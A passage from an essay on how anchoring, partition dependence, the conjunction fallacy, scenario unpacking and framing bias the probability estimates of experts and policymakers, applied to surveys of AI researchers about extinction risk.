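Finally, the feeling would have to change her probability estimate, and much of the research measures something else. In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) gave 85 students identical graphs of a risk rising with exposure, labelled as either lung cancer from smoking or car crashes from speeding. Students rated the cancer risk as higher, and their cancer ratings rose less between the low and high levels of risk. The ratings combined how risky something was with how important it was to avoid, so a worse outcome deserves a higher rating even if it is no more likely. The students had also said that lung cancer is more likely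 to kill than a crash is, so these results needn't mean that emotion overrode the numbers.

In an older experiment that Heard and Rakow describe, probability had a much larger effect on what people would pay to avoid losing money than on what they would pay to avoid pain. They would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock. If extinction is more like the shock, researchers who think it 1% likely might sound almost as worried as those who think it 20% likely. That would affect how they talk about AI and what policies they support, but they could still give consistent probabilities when asked.

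The frequency estimates in Tversky and Johnson's experiments are closer to the estimates experts give in AI surveys, and those surveys could easily use the same design. Before answering the question about extinction, AI researchers could read a distressing story unrelated to AI, a cheerful one, a warning about AI, or nothing. If the distressing story raised their estimates, that would be a bias, since it contains no facts that bear on what AI will do. If only the warning raised them, general mood would not be the reason, though fear of AI still might be.

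## Arbitrary numbers and professional judgment

Psychologists have rarely manipulated the feelings of experts at work, but they have often shown experts irrelevant numbers. Real estate agents, judges and lawyers have taken part in anchoring experiments based on their own jobs. These experiments are a better guide to how AI researchers might respond than experiments on students, although none of the professionals was judging the chance of something that had never happened.

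### Real estate agents and listing prices

For *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents and students tour a house that was for sale. Everyone received the same information about the house and its neighborhood, except for the listing price, which was one of four values. Independent appraisers had valued the house at $135,000. The table shows the average prices participants said would be reasonable to pay.

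| Listing price | Agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $111,454 | $107,916 |
| $129,900 | $123,209 | $120,457 |
| $139,900 | $124,653 | $123,785 |
| $149,900 | $127,318 | $138,885 |

A common measure of anchoring, the anchoring index, divides the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors. For the agents, it is

(127,318 − 111,454) / (149,900 − 119,900) = 53%

For the students, it is 103%. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations.

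By this measure, the agents' experience halved the influence of the listing price. Experience made less difference in a companion experiment with a cheaper house, where the index was 41% for agents and 48% for students. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study that also compared agents with students, found an index of 67% for the agents.

A listing price carries some information, however, because sellers know things about a house that a visitor can't see. A high price is therefore some evidence of a better house, and a careful agent might reasonably give it some weight, though most of these agents didn't think they had given it much. To show that an anchor causes a bias, researchers need a number that carries no information.

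### Judges, lawyers and loaded dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used arbitrary numbers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one study, junior lawyers read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. Englich reports in *Blind or Biased?* (2006) that 79% of the lawyers called this number irrelevant to their decision.

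Even so, those who threw a nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, and those who threw a three gave about five. Judges took part in a companion study rather than this one, although some popular accounts, such as one on interest.co.nz, describe the dice-throwers as judges. The judges and prosecutors in the companion study had an average of 13 years' experience. They read the same case and were told that the prosecutor's demand was a random number. In a third study, a journalist asked legal professionals whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than a particular number of years.

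| Source of the number | Participants | Low anchor | High anchor | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 | 1 year | 3 years | 0.83 |
| Random number | 39 | 3 months | 9 months | 0.71 |
| Dice | 52 | 3 months | 9 months | 0.80 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average sentences, divided by the typical spread of sentences within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. But these studies were small, so their results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the random-number study runs from almost zero to about twice the reported effect.

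Experience didn't seem to help. According to Englich, experienced judges gave sentences as biased as those of junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling more certain of them. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe another experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer when he demanded 34 months than when he demanded 12.

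The researchers think that an anchor affects which arguments come to mind. In a fourth study, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one. If this is right, anchors change what people believe as well as the numbers they report. An AI researcher asked whether the risk of extinction is above or below 50% might think of more reasons to worry than one asked about 1%.

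The largest review of legal anchoring, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were lawyers, judges or law students. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and others compared a high anchor with a low one.

| Effect size (*d*) | Anchor or no anchor | High or low anchor |
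|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All participants, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Publication bias arises when studies that find no effect stay unpublished, which makes the effect look larger than it is. The correction estimated that 14 results were missing from each group of studies, and it reduced both average effects by about a third, though they remained substantial. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections work poorly when the true effects vary from study to study, as they probably do here.

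Professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in both comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups also mostly took part in different studies, with different cases and anchors, so the review can't show how much expertise protects against anchoring. It does suggest that an upper limit on the answer gives little protection, because anchors clearly affected prison terms even within a range fixed by law. This is some reason to expect anchors to affect probabilities, which also have an upper limit, 100%.

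The review found less support for the idea that anchors work by bringing arguments to mind. On that theory, anchoring should be stronger when people first have to say whether the right answer is above or below the anchor, but across the legal studies, asking for this comparison made no significant difference.

### Which anchoring results hold up

Several well-known findings in psychology have failed to appear when other teams repeated the experiments, but basic anchoring has been replicated. BITSS's *A replication example* describes the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories in 11 countries repeated experiments on 13 published effects. Anchoring was among those that clearly replicated.

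Two of the failures in the same project were experiments on behavioral priming, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change people's attitudes or actions without their noticing. Seeing an American flag didn't make people more conservative, and seeing money didn't make them more accepting of the existing social system.

Other priming experiments have replicated no better. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* examined 70 close replications, of which only 12 (17%) found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study, so none of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded.

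For AI surveys, the contrast suggests paying more attention to numbers in the questions than to subtle cues around them. A 10% risk mentioned in a question could easily influence the answers, but there is much less reason to think that a logo on the invitation would.

Not every number works as an anchor, though. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found that high and low anchors produced answers 0.83 standard deviations apart on average. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or merely happened to be in view. The preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports weaker anchoring among people who knew more about the subject, in the published studies and in a new preregistered study of 1,968 people.

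This casts some doubt on the dice result, and other experiments add to that doubt. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the website LessWrong, discusses a famous study in which 55 business students first said whether they would buy wine and other goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then offered more for the goods. One later team got similar results with the same method. Two other teams generated the number by rolling dice in front of the participants and found no effect.

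The two failures may have nothing to do with the dice, because participants in those experiments set selling prices, whereas the students set buying prices. The junior lawyers may also have given the dice more weight because the total appeared on their forms as the prosecutor's demand. A judge normally has to take such a demand seriously, and that habit may be hard to drop even when the number is obviously meaningless.

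One commenter on the LessWrong review recalled a forecasting workshop where about a dozen people could look up facts online before estimating the probability of an event. They learned afterwards that half their sheets had a large number printed in the corner and half had a small one. The average estimate was about ten times higher in the large-number group than in the small-number group. With about six people in each group, one or two high answers could have caused the difference. Another commenter pointed out that a much larger replication of a published study on incidental numbers like these had found no effect.

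There is even less evidence that numbers can act as anchors when people don't consciously see them. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two large, preregistered attempts to repeat a 2005 experiment on this effect, and both failed.

AI experts are more likely to encounter informative anchors than random ones. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance after seeing that figure in headlines may be anchoring on it or sensibly deferring to her colleagues. An experiment could separate the two by telling some researchers that the number came from a survey of their colleagues and others that a computer had picked it at random.

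Nuclear war is probably the closest topic to AI in the anchoring literature. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter, describes surveys that its author gave to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. The author chose nuclear war because most people had already thought about it and cared deeply about it. Respondents who first considered a high probability of nuclear war gave higher estimates than those who first considered a low one. They were not nuclear experts, but their answers suggest that caring about a danger doesn't protect people from anchors.

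### How clinicians judge dangerous patients

The choice of response scale can also influence professionals' probability estimates. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists case summaries of real patients hospitalized with mental disorders and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone after leaving the hospital. The clinicians gave lower estimates when the scale offered more small probabilities to choose from. Instructions on how to make such judgments didn't remove the difference.

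The options may have hinted at which answers were normal, like the answer buttons in the AI Impacts poll. Specialists may rely on such hints as members of the public do, even though assessing dangerous patients is part of their work. A clinician who is sure that one patient is more dangerous than another may still have no clear sense of whether the first patient's risk is 5% or 20%.

The researchers also compared probabilities with frequencies, such as "10 out of 100". On average, clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales. But they tended to consider a patient more dangerous if they had put the risk at 10 out of 100 than if they had put it at 10%.

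A similar difference appeared when clinicians received someone else's estimate and had to decide whether to discharge the patient. Of those who read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. According to the follow-up paper *Communicating Violence Risk*, the usual interpretation is that frequencies are easier to visualize. Clinicians who read "20 out of 100" may picture 20 violent people, whereas "20%" doesn't bring to mind anyone in particular.

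Since 20% and 20 out of 100 are the same number, this is a framing effect in the strict sense, and it occurred among specialists making a decision that is part of their job.

The results also make answers in odds formats such as "1 in X" harder to interpret. The clinicians gave lower numbers on frequency scales but took each number more seriously, so someone who gives a lower number may not be less worried. An AI expert might likewise write 3% on one form and 1 in 100 on another while feeling equally concerned. To check this, a survey could ask how seriously governments should treat the risk, as well as how probable it is.

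### Spreading probability over the listed outcomes

Surveys often list several possible outcomes and ask respondents to divide 100% among them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, show that the answers depend on how the survey divides up the possibilities, an effect they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability, then adjust too little toward what they believe.

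Five studies tested this. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but expertise in probability didn't eliminate it. In the final study, leading decision analysts, whose profession involves designing such questions, were also susceptible.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this kind of answer as a mixture of two things, the person's view of the evidence and an equal share for every outcome. In simplified form, the model is

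answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of listed outcomes and *w* is the weight on equal shares. Suppose an expert's view of the evidence implies a 5% chance of extinction, and she puts a weight of 20% on equal shares. A survey offers her three outcomes: flourishing, little change and extinction. Her answer for extinction is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 33.3% = 10.7%

If the survey instead splits flourishing and little change into five narrower outcomes, extinction becomes one of six:

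0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 16.7% = 7.3%

Both versions have the same definition of extinction and the same evidence. The table adds an estimate from a colleague who thinks extinction is fifty times less likely.

| Number of outcomes | Equal share | Answer if belief is 5% | Answer if belief is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 33.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Six | 16.7% | 7.3% | 3.4% |

Equal shares inflate small probabilities the most. With three outcomes, the two experts' answers differ by a factor of only 1.6, so a reader of the survey would have little idea how much they disagree.

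A survey could correct for this by randomly assigning people to the two versions. If everyone behaved like the first expert, the averages would differ by 3.3 percentage points. The equal shares differ by 16.7 points, so their weight must be 3.3/16.7, or 20%, which implies an underlying belief of 5%. Real respondents would vary more, but the gap would still give a rough estimate of the bias.

In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers' average probability of catastrophe was 16.2% when they considered it alone but 9% when an "extremely bad" outcome was one of five options. Partition dependence, the tendency to shift estimates toward an equal share for each option, might explain the difference. The equal share is 50% for a single event, which either happens or doesn't, and 20% for five options. Giving equal shares a weight of 24% and an underlying belief of 5.5% the remaining weight would reproduce both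 averages.

The 2022 survey counts against this explanation, because its averages of 15.7% and 14% would imply a weight of only about 6%. There is no obvious reason why researchers' tendency to spread probability evenly would quadruple in a year. Partition dependence may have contributed to the 2023 gap, but something else probably caused most of it.

A question can also suggest a partition without listing any options. People asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and their answers lean toward one half. People asked how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday tend to think of seven possibilities, and their answers lean toward one seventh. "Will AI cause human extinction?" and "What will be the long-run effect of AI?" might differ in the same way. LEAP's menu of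 three scenarios for 2030 could pull the probability given to each scenario toward one third.

Relevant experience seems to help in other tasks too. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people with more experience distinguishing the options were less influenced by how the researchers had grouped them. But AI researchers may not have the right kind of experience for questions about extinction. A real estate agent regularly learns what houses sell for, and a judge sees many similar cases. AI researchers have much to draw on when they forecast next year's models, but they have no record of past outcomes for judging whether 5% or 0.1% is the better estimate of the chance of extinction.

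## Imagined futures and political forecasters

A forecaster who has no past outcomes to go on can try to imagine how an event would come about. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that a plausible story can lead even professional forecasters into a logical error.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the two psychologists tested 115 people attending an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that, in that same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations.

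The second event can't be more likely than the first, because any future with both an invasion and a break in relations is a future with a break. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The same thing happened with a second question for the forecasters and with a question for students in Canada. All the averages in the table are geometric means.

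| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet relations break off | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The Poland story more than tripled the estimate, but both numbers were very low. Participants chose from nine probabilities, including 0.1% and 0.5%, so the typical difference between the groups was about one step on the scale.

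Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so the forecasters can't have compared them and taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

A better defense of the forecasters is that the mention of Poland reminded them of a real danger. If so, the group that read the longer statement may have given the more sensible answer, and the other group's mistake was not considering an invasion. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. Still, Poland was under martial law at the time, so the idea of a Soviet invasion can hardly have been new to professional forecasters.

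### Why a cause makes an outcome more believable

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion of Poland is 2% likely and, if it happened, would have a 20% chance of causing a break in relations. The probability of both is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%. If she starts from the 20% and adjusts downward, she may adjust too little, leaving her estimate too high. AI researchers may have done something similar when they answered an ESPAI question that named loss of control as the cause of a catastrophe.

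Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told 115 students that a health survey had included a randomly chosen man, Mr. F., and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. In another version, the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. Only 29% of students made the error in that version. The added detail was equally likely in both versions, but a man's age helps to explain his own heart attack and not a stranger's.

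Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. 23% of them ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict", but 50% did when the first finding was "he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police".

Adding a cause or motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. This would explain why the effect was smaller for oil, since anyone who imagines Americans using 30% less oil will probably think of high prices anyway.

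The best-known study of political experts found that they were more impressionable than other people. We might expect them to be less so, since specialists already know most of the ways an event in their field could happen.

### Canada's 158%

Some consultants offer to reduce businesspeople's overconfidence by having them imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story about how each one could happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring the forecasts of political experts, tried this technique on some of them and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, and another the future of the Japanese economy.

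Econlib (2006), an economics website, describes an exercise in which experts worked through increasingly specific stories about Canada's future. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta considers its options with the United States. The possible outcomes covered every case and no two could happen together, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. The experts' totals were about 100% before the exercise and averaged 158% afterward.

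Psychologists call breaking a broad outcome into specific possibilities "unpacking". An expert who concentrates on one story at a time can find each one believable, and it takes effort to remember that every percentage point she gives to one future has to come from another. LeCompte adds, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that more detail made the problem worse. The effect was also stronger for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same, and stronger for experts than for well-informed people from outside the field.

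Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises affected them more. Foxes who specialized in the country in question were affected most. Hedgehogs were less affected because they were quicker to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theories.

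The reason may be that foxes are more willing to change their minds. LeCompte reports that when events proved the experts' forecasts wrong, foxes revised their beliefs 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs only 19%. This willingness helps foxes learn from real events, but it may also make them respond to events they have only imagined.

The two groups also corrected themselves differently after Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities were impossible. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the relative probabilities from the exercise. Suppose, for example, that an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. She then imagines four ways it could happen and gives each of them 20%, but only slightly lowers the chance that Canada stays together.

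| Outcome | Before | After the stories | Corrected like a hedgehog | Corrected like a fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada breaks up | 20% | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| Canada stays together | 80% | 78% | 80% | 49% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% | 100% |

The fox corrects her estimates by dividing each one by 1.58. They add up to 1 again, but her probability of a breakup is still two and a half times what it was before she imagined the scenarios.

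Higher estimates might have been justified if the stories had revealed real dangers. Tetlock found that the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for things that didn't happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Two countries are a small sample, and in Canada, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%. If the vote had gone the other way, the experts who had raised their estimates might have looked farsighted, although their probabilities would still have been mistaken because they added up to 158%, more than the possible 100%.

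These results suggest that imagining an alarming or utopian AI future in detail could make it seem more likely. Because both kinds of future involve enormous change, experts who imagine them might assign too low a probability to a future in which AI changes relatively little. An expert who spent a day on both kinds of story might even raise her estimates of both catastrophe and flourishing.

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates after weeks of reading and debate, even though most were superforecasters, who tend to think like foxes and so might be especially influenced by detailed stories about AI. They had opponents to argue with and a single main question to answer, while Tetlock's experts had to dwell on one imagined future after another. This difference may matter more than how long people spend on a subject.

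### Whether to imagine more scenarios

Forecasters often hear that they should consider more possible futures. Tetlock's results are compatible with this advice, but they suggest that people shouldn't estimate a scenario's probability by how convincing it has become. Two decades earlier, Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

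A simple precaution is to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first and then divide it among the stories. If Canada has a 20% chance of breaking up, that 20% is divided among the four stories about how it might do so. A forecaster who finds the stories more likely than that can still raise the total, but she has to do so deliberately and say which other outcome has become less likely. Checking that the final numbers add up to 100% isn't enough, because the fox's numbers in the example did so with a breakup at 51%.

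Tetlock still saw value in scenarios. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with explicit judgments of how likely each one is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses them to find questions that forecasters can answer sooner. In one example, rapid progress in AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. Experts had suggested early warning signs for this scenario in 2015. A good set of signs should be closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another, so that each provides new information.

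With this method, a vivid story influences which questions people ask but doesn't have to influence their answers. If the early signs don't appear, forecasters have a reason to lower their estimates regardless of how the story makes them feel. Karger and colleagues also recommend giving participants practice with probabilities below 1% before asking about threats to humanity, since many of the individual stories will warrant probabilities that low.

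Imagining the past in detail may be more helpful than imagining the future. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Thinking through the conditions that existed when they made a forecast partly corrected Tetlock's experts' memories of it. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, especially among foxes.

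### When each pathway has a number

Unpacking can raise estimates in other professions too. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) cites a study in which lawyers predicting trial outcomes gave higher probabilities to possibilities that the researchers described in more detail. Other studies have found that listing causes makes product failures and patients' survival seem more likely. But Karmarkar and Kupor's own experiments show that the effect can reverse when each cause comes with its own probability.

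In the first experiment, 376 online workers read about a new infection, spread by flea bites, that every person had a 58% chance of catching. One group read that a single kind of flea spread it. A second group read that seven kinds did, and a third also read the probability of infection from each of the seven, which added up to 58%. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

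| Information about causes | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds, no separate probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds, each with its probability | 47.9 |

Listing the causes raised the rating by about 5 points, while adding probabilities to the same list lowered it by about 8. The chance of infection was 58% in every case.

Adding one unlikely pathway is enough to produce the drop in perceived likelihood. In another experiment, one group read that a drug causes headaches in 70% of patients by acting on a protein. A second group read this too, but also that the drug causes headaches in a further 0.001% by acting on a second protein. The second group rated headaches as less likely (6.9 against 7.5 on a ten-point scale), although the total risk they had read about was slightly higher.

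The researchers suggest this happens because small numbers prompt people to think of reasons why the outcome won't occur. In a further experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts. Such reasons made up about 16% of the thoughts from participants who saw separate probabilities, compared with 10% from those who saw only the total. The instructions asked participants to label their thoughts as about why the outcome was likely or unlikely, which may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for.

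The drop also affected what people wanted to do. In an experiment on vitamin B12, participants read that a deficiency harms the immune system in 96% of people. When the researchers divided this risk among 21 proteins, its average likelihood rating fell from 79 to 54, and the share of people who asked where to buy the vitamin fell from 50.5% to 43.5%.

These experiments measured how likely an outcome seemed to people who already knew its probability. Someone who has just read "58%" and moves an unmarked slider to 48 may still say 58% if asked for a number. However, no one can tell experts estimating the risk from AI what the true total is. The participants were also online workers answering questions about invented medical facts, so a specialist who knows why each pathway has the probability it does might react differently.

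Karmarkar and Kupor's results are still compatible with Tetlock's. His experts spent time on each story and then came up with their own probabilities, which were too high, whereas Karmarkar and Kupor gave people small probabilities and hardly any story. If both findings apply to AI, a report that vividly describes seven routes to catastrophe could raise readers' estimates, while a table that gives each route a 1% chance could lower them.

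The choice of examples can affect probability estimates even when no numbers are given. Karmarkar and Kupor describe earlier research in which people gave death from disease a lower probability when the wording listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis and all other diseases than when it just used "disease", although both wordings cover the same deaths. Unusual examples such as cirrhosis may distract people from more common ones. By the same logic, a survey that illustrated the dangers of AI with the strangest possibilities might make catastrophe seem less likely than a survey with no examples.

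### When detail should change an estimate

A detail can be part of the event someone is forecasting or information about the world. Adding a detail to the event can never raise its probability, but information about the world can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The Polish example makes this clearer. Suppose again that an invasion is 2% likely and would lead to a break in relations 20% of the time, and that without an invasion the chance of a break is 0.1%. Then

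P(break) = 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

The invasion and the break together have a probability of 0.4%, lower than 0.5%, as it must be. But a forecaster who reads a story about an invasion may have good reason to change her estimate of a break, depending on what she learns from it.

| What she learns from the story | Her estimate of a break |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because she had already counted this route | Stays at 0.5% |
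| An invasion is a possible route, which she had overlooked | Rises from 0.1% to 0.5% |
| The invasion has really begun | Rises from 0.5% to 20% |
| An invasion would lead to a break only 5% of the time | Falls from 0.5% to 0.2% |

The last case is realistic. The United States had kept diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union after Soviet troops entered Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. A detailed scenario that reminded forecasters of this history should have made a break in relations seem less likely.

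Much of the detail in a good story makes events easier to picture but provides no evidence that they will happen. A scenario about AI might, for example, name the company, the month and the engineer who notices something wrong. A researcher who reads it should raise her estimate of catastrophe only if it describes a route she had overlooked or shows that a familiar one is more likely than she thought.

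A detailed story can also reasonably lower an estimate by exposing a weak step. "AI takes over" may sound plausible until someone tries to explain how the system gets the equipment it needs. A doubtful step makes the outcome less likely if every version of the story depends on it. Otherwise, the outcome could still happen in other ways.

### Errors in both directions

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that biases like the conjunction fallacy can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the chance of a global catastrophe. People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of likely events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will.

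Tversky and Kahneman had made a similar point about plans. A successful plan is easy to imagine as a series of steps, each of which will probably work. Failure is harder to imagine because it can happen in many ways, none of them likely. Suppose a plan for developing AI safely has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The plan therefore has a 40% chance of failing somewhere, although every step looks safe. A utopian account of AI can mislead in this way even if it is accurate about each step.

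The same person can make both errors about catastrophe. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A forecaster who has just read a gripping account of one route might give that route a probability of 3% when it should be 1%. If she thinks about no other route, she might also put the overall risk at 3% when it should be 18%.

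Knowing that stories influence someone isn't enough to correct her estimate. A critic who says that fears about AI come from science fiction may be right about a particular scenario and still underestimate the total risk. But listing more dangers isn't a safe remedy either, because it can lead to the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. The 18% total is correct only if each of the twenty routes has a 1% chance. If each has only a 0.05% chance, the total is about 1%, and someone who finds every story a little too believable could easily miss the difference.

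## How policymakers respond to framing and stories

Policymakers have to act on forecasters' estimates. A story about AI could get a legislator's attention, change her estimate of a risk, or change her vote, and it could do any one of these without the others. Most experiments on policymakers measure attention or decisions, and few measure probability estimates.

### What legislators clicked on

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on policymakers and AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each email also framed AI policy as either a matter of technological competition or a matter of ethics. According to a summary on The Living Library, one story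 was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

The researchers measured engagement by counting how often people clicked on links to further material and registered for or attended a webinar. Engagement was 34% higher for stories and 28% higher for expert information than for the control emails, and the researchers consider the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either kind of message.

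Offices responded more to both stories and expert information in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

The experiment shows that stories attract attention even on a technical subject. But it measured clicks rather than probability estimates, so it can't show whether anyone came away thinking that AI was more dangerous. A legislator might click on a story because she doubts it, or an aide might click because the office needs a position on AI.

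Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Childcare differs greatly from AI, but the result is a reason not to treat clicks as a sign of agreement.

### Politicians and the 600 lives

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested politicians' decisions more directly by giving standard decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to members of the public in the same countries. One was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, worded in terms of lives saved for some participants and deaths for others. The table shows how many participants chose the gamble over the certain option, as estimated in the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

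| Group | Participants | Lives saved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian politicians | 82 | 41% | 83% |
| Canadian politicians | 43 | 34% | 79% |
| Israeli politicians | 29 | 53% | 69% |
| All politicians | 154 | 41% | 80% |
| Public | 1,557 | 36% | 71% |

The wording changed politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the public's by 35. That difference could easily be due to chance, so this is good evidence that politicians are susceptible to framing, but not that they are more susceptible than the public.

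In another problem, participants chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% for both. Among politicians, 69% chose the first plan when the researchers presented it as the status quo, but only 34% did when they presented the second that way. Among the public, the share fell from 68% to 40%. The 35-point swing among politicians suggests that support for an AI bill depends a great deal on whether it sounds like a continuation of existing policy or a departure from it, though favoring existing policy may be reasonable because changing course has drawbacks.

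Sheffer and colleagues also conclude that politicians are more prone than the public to keep funding a losing program, but the evidence is weaker. In the scenario, a government loan program has lost money and its managers ask for another $100 million. Among politicians, 84% agreed, compared with 71% of the public. However, the managers also project that the extension will return the new money and recover the earlier loss, so anyone who believes them should vote yes. Politicians may trust such projections more. They were also no more willing to continue after a $200 million loss than after a $50 million one.

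Politicians did not have to judge how likely something was in any of these problems. The disease problem gives the odds of the gamble, so the wording affected people's choices even though they already had the probabilities. Similarly, a politician who accepts an estimate of a 5% risk of harm from AI could support different policies depending on whether her adviser mentions that risk or the 95% chance of avoiding harm.

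### Why experience might strengthen framing

*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna et al., 2014) found that intelligence agents, who make risky decisions for a living, showed larger framing biases than college students and were more confident in their decisions. Reyna and colleagues gave agents, students and other adults 30 problems in which equivalent outcomes were described as gains or losses.

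The researchers had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information both as exact wording and numbers and as gist, or basic meaning. People rely more on gist as they gain experience. This usually helps them, because an experienced agent can see what matters in a situation without working through every detail.

In the disease problem, though, the gist hides the equivalence. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people. Someone who does the arithmetic sees that the expected number of survivors is the same as with the certain option:

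1/3 × 600 = 200

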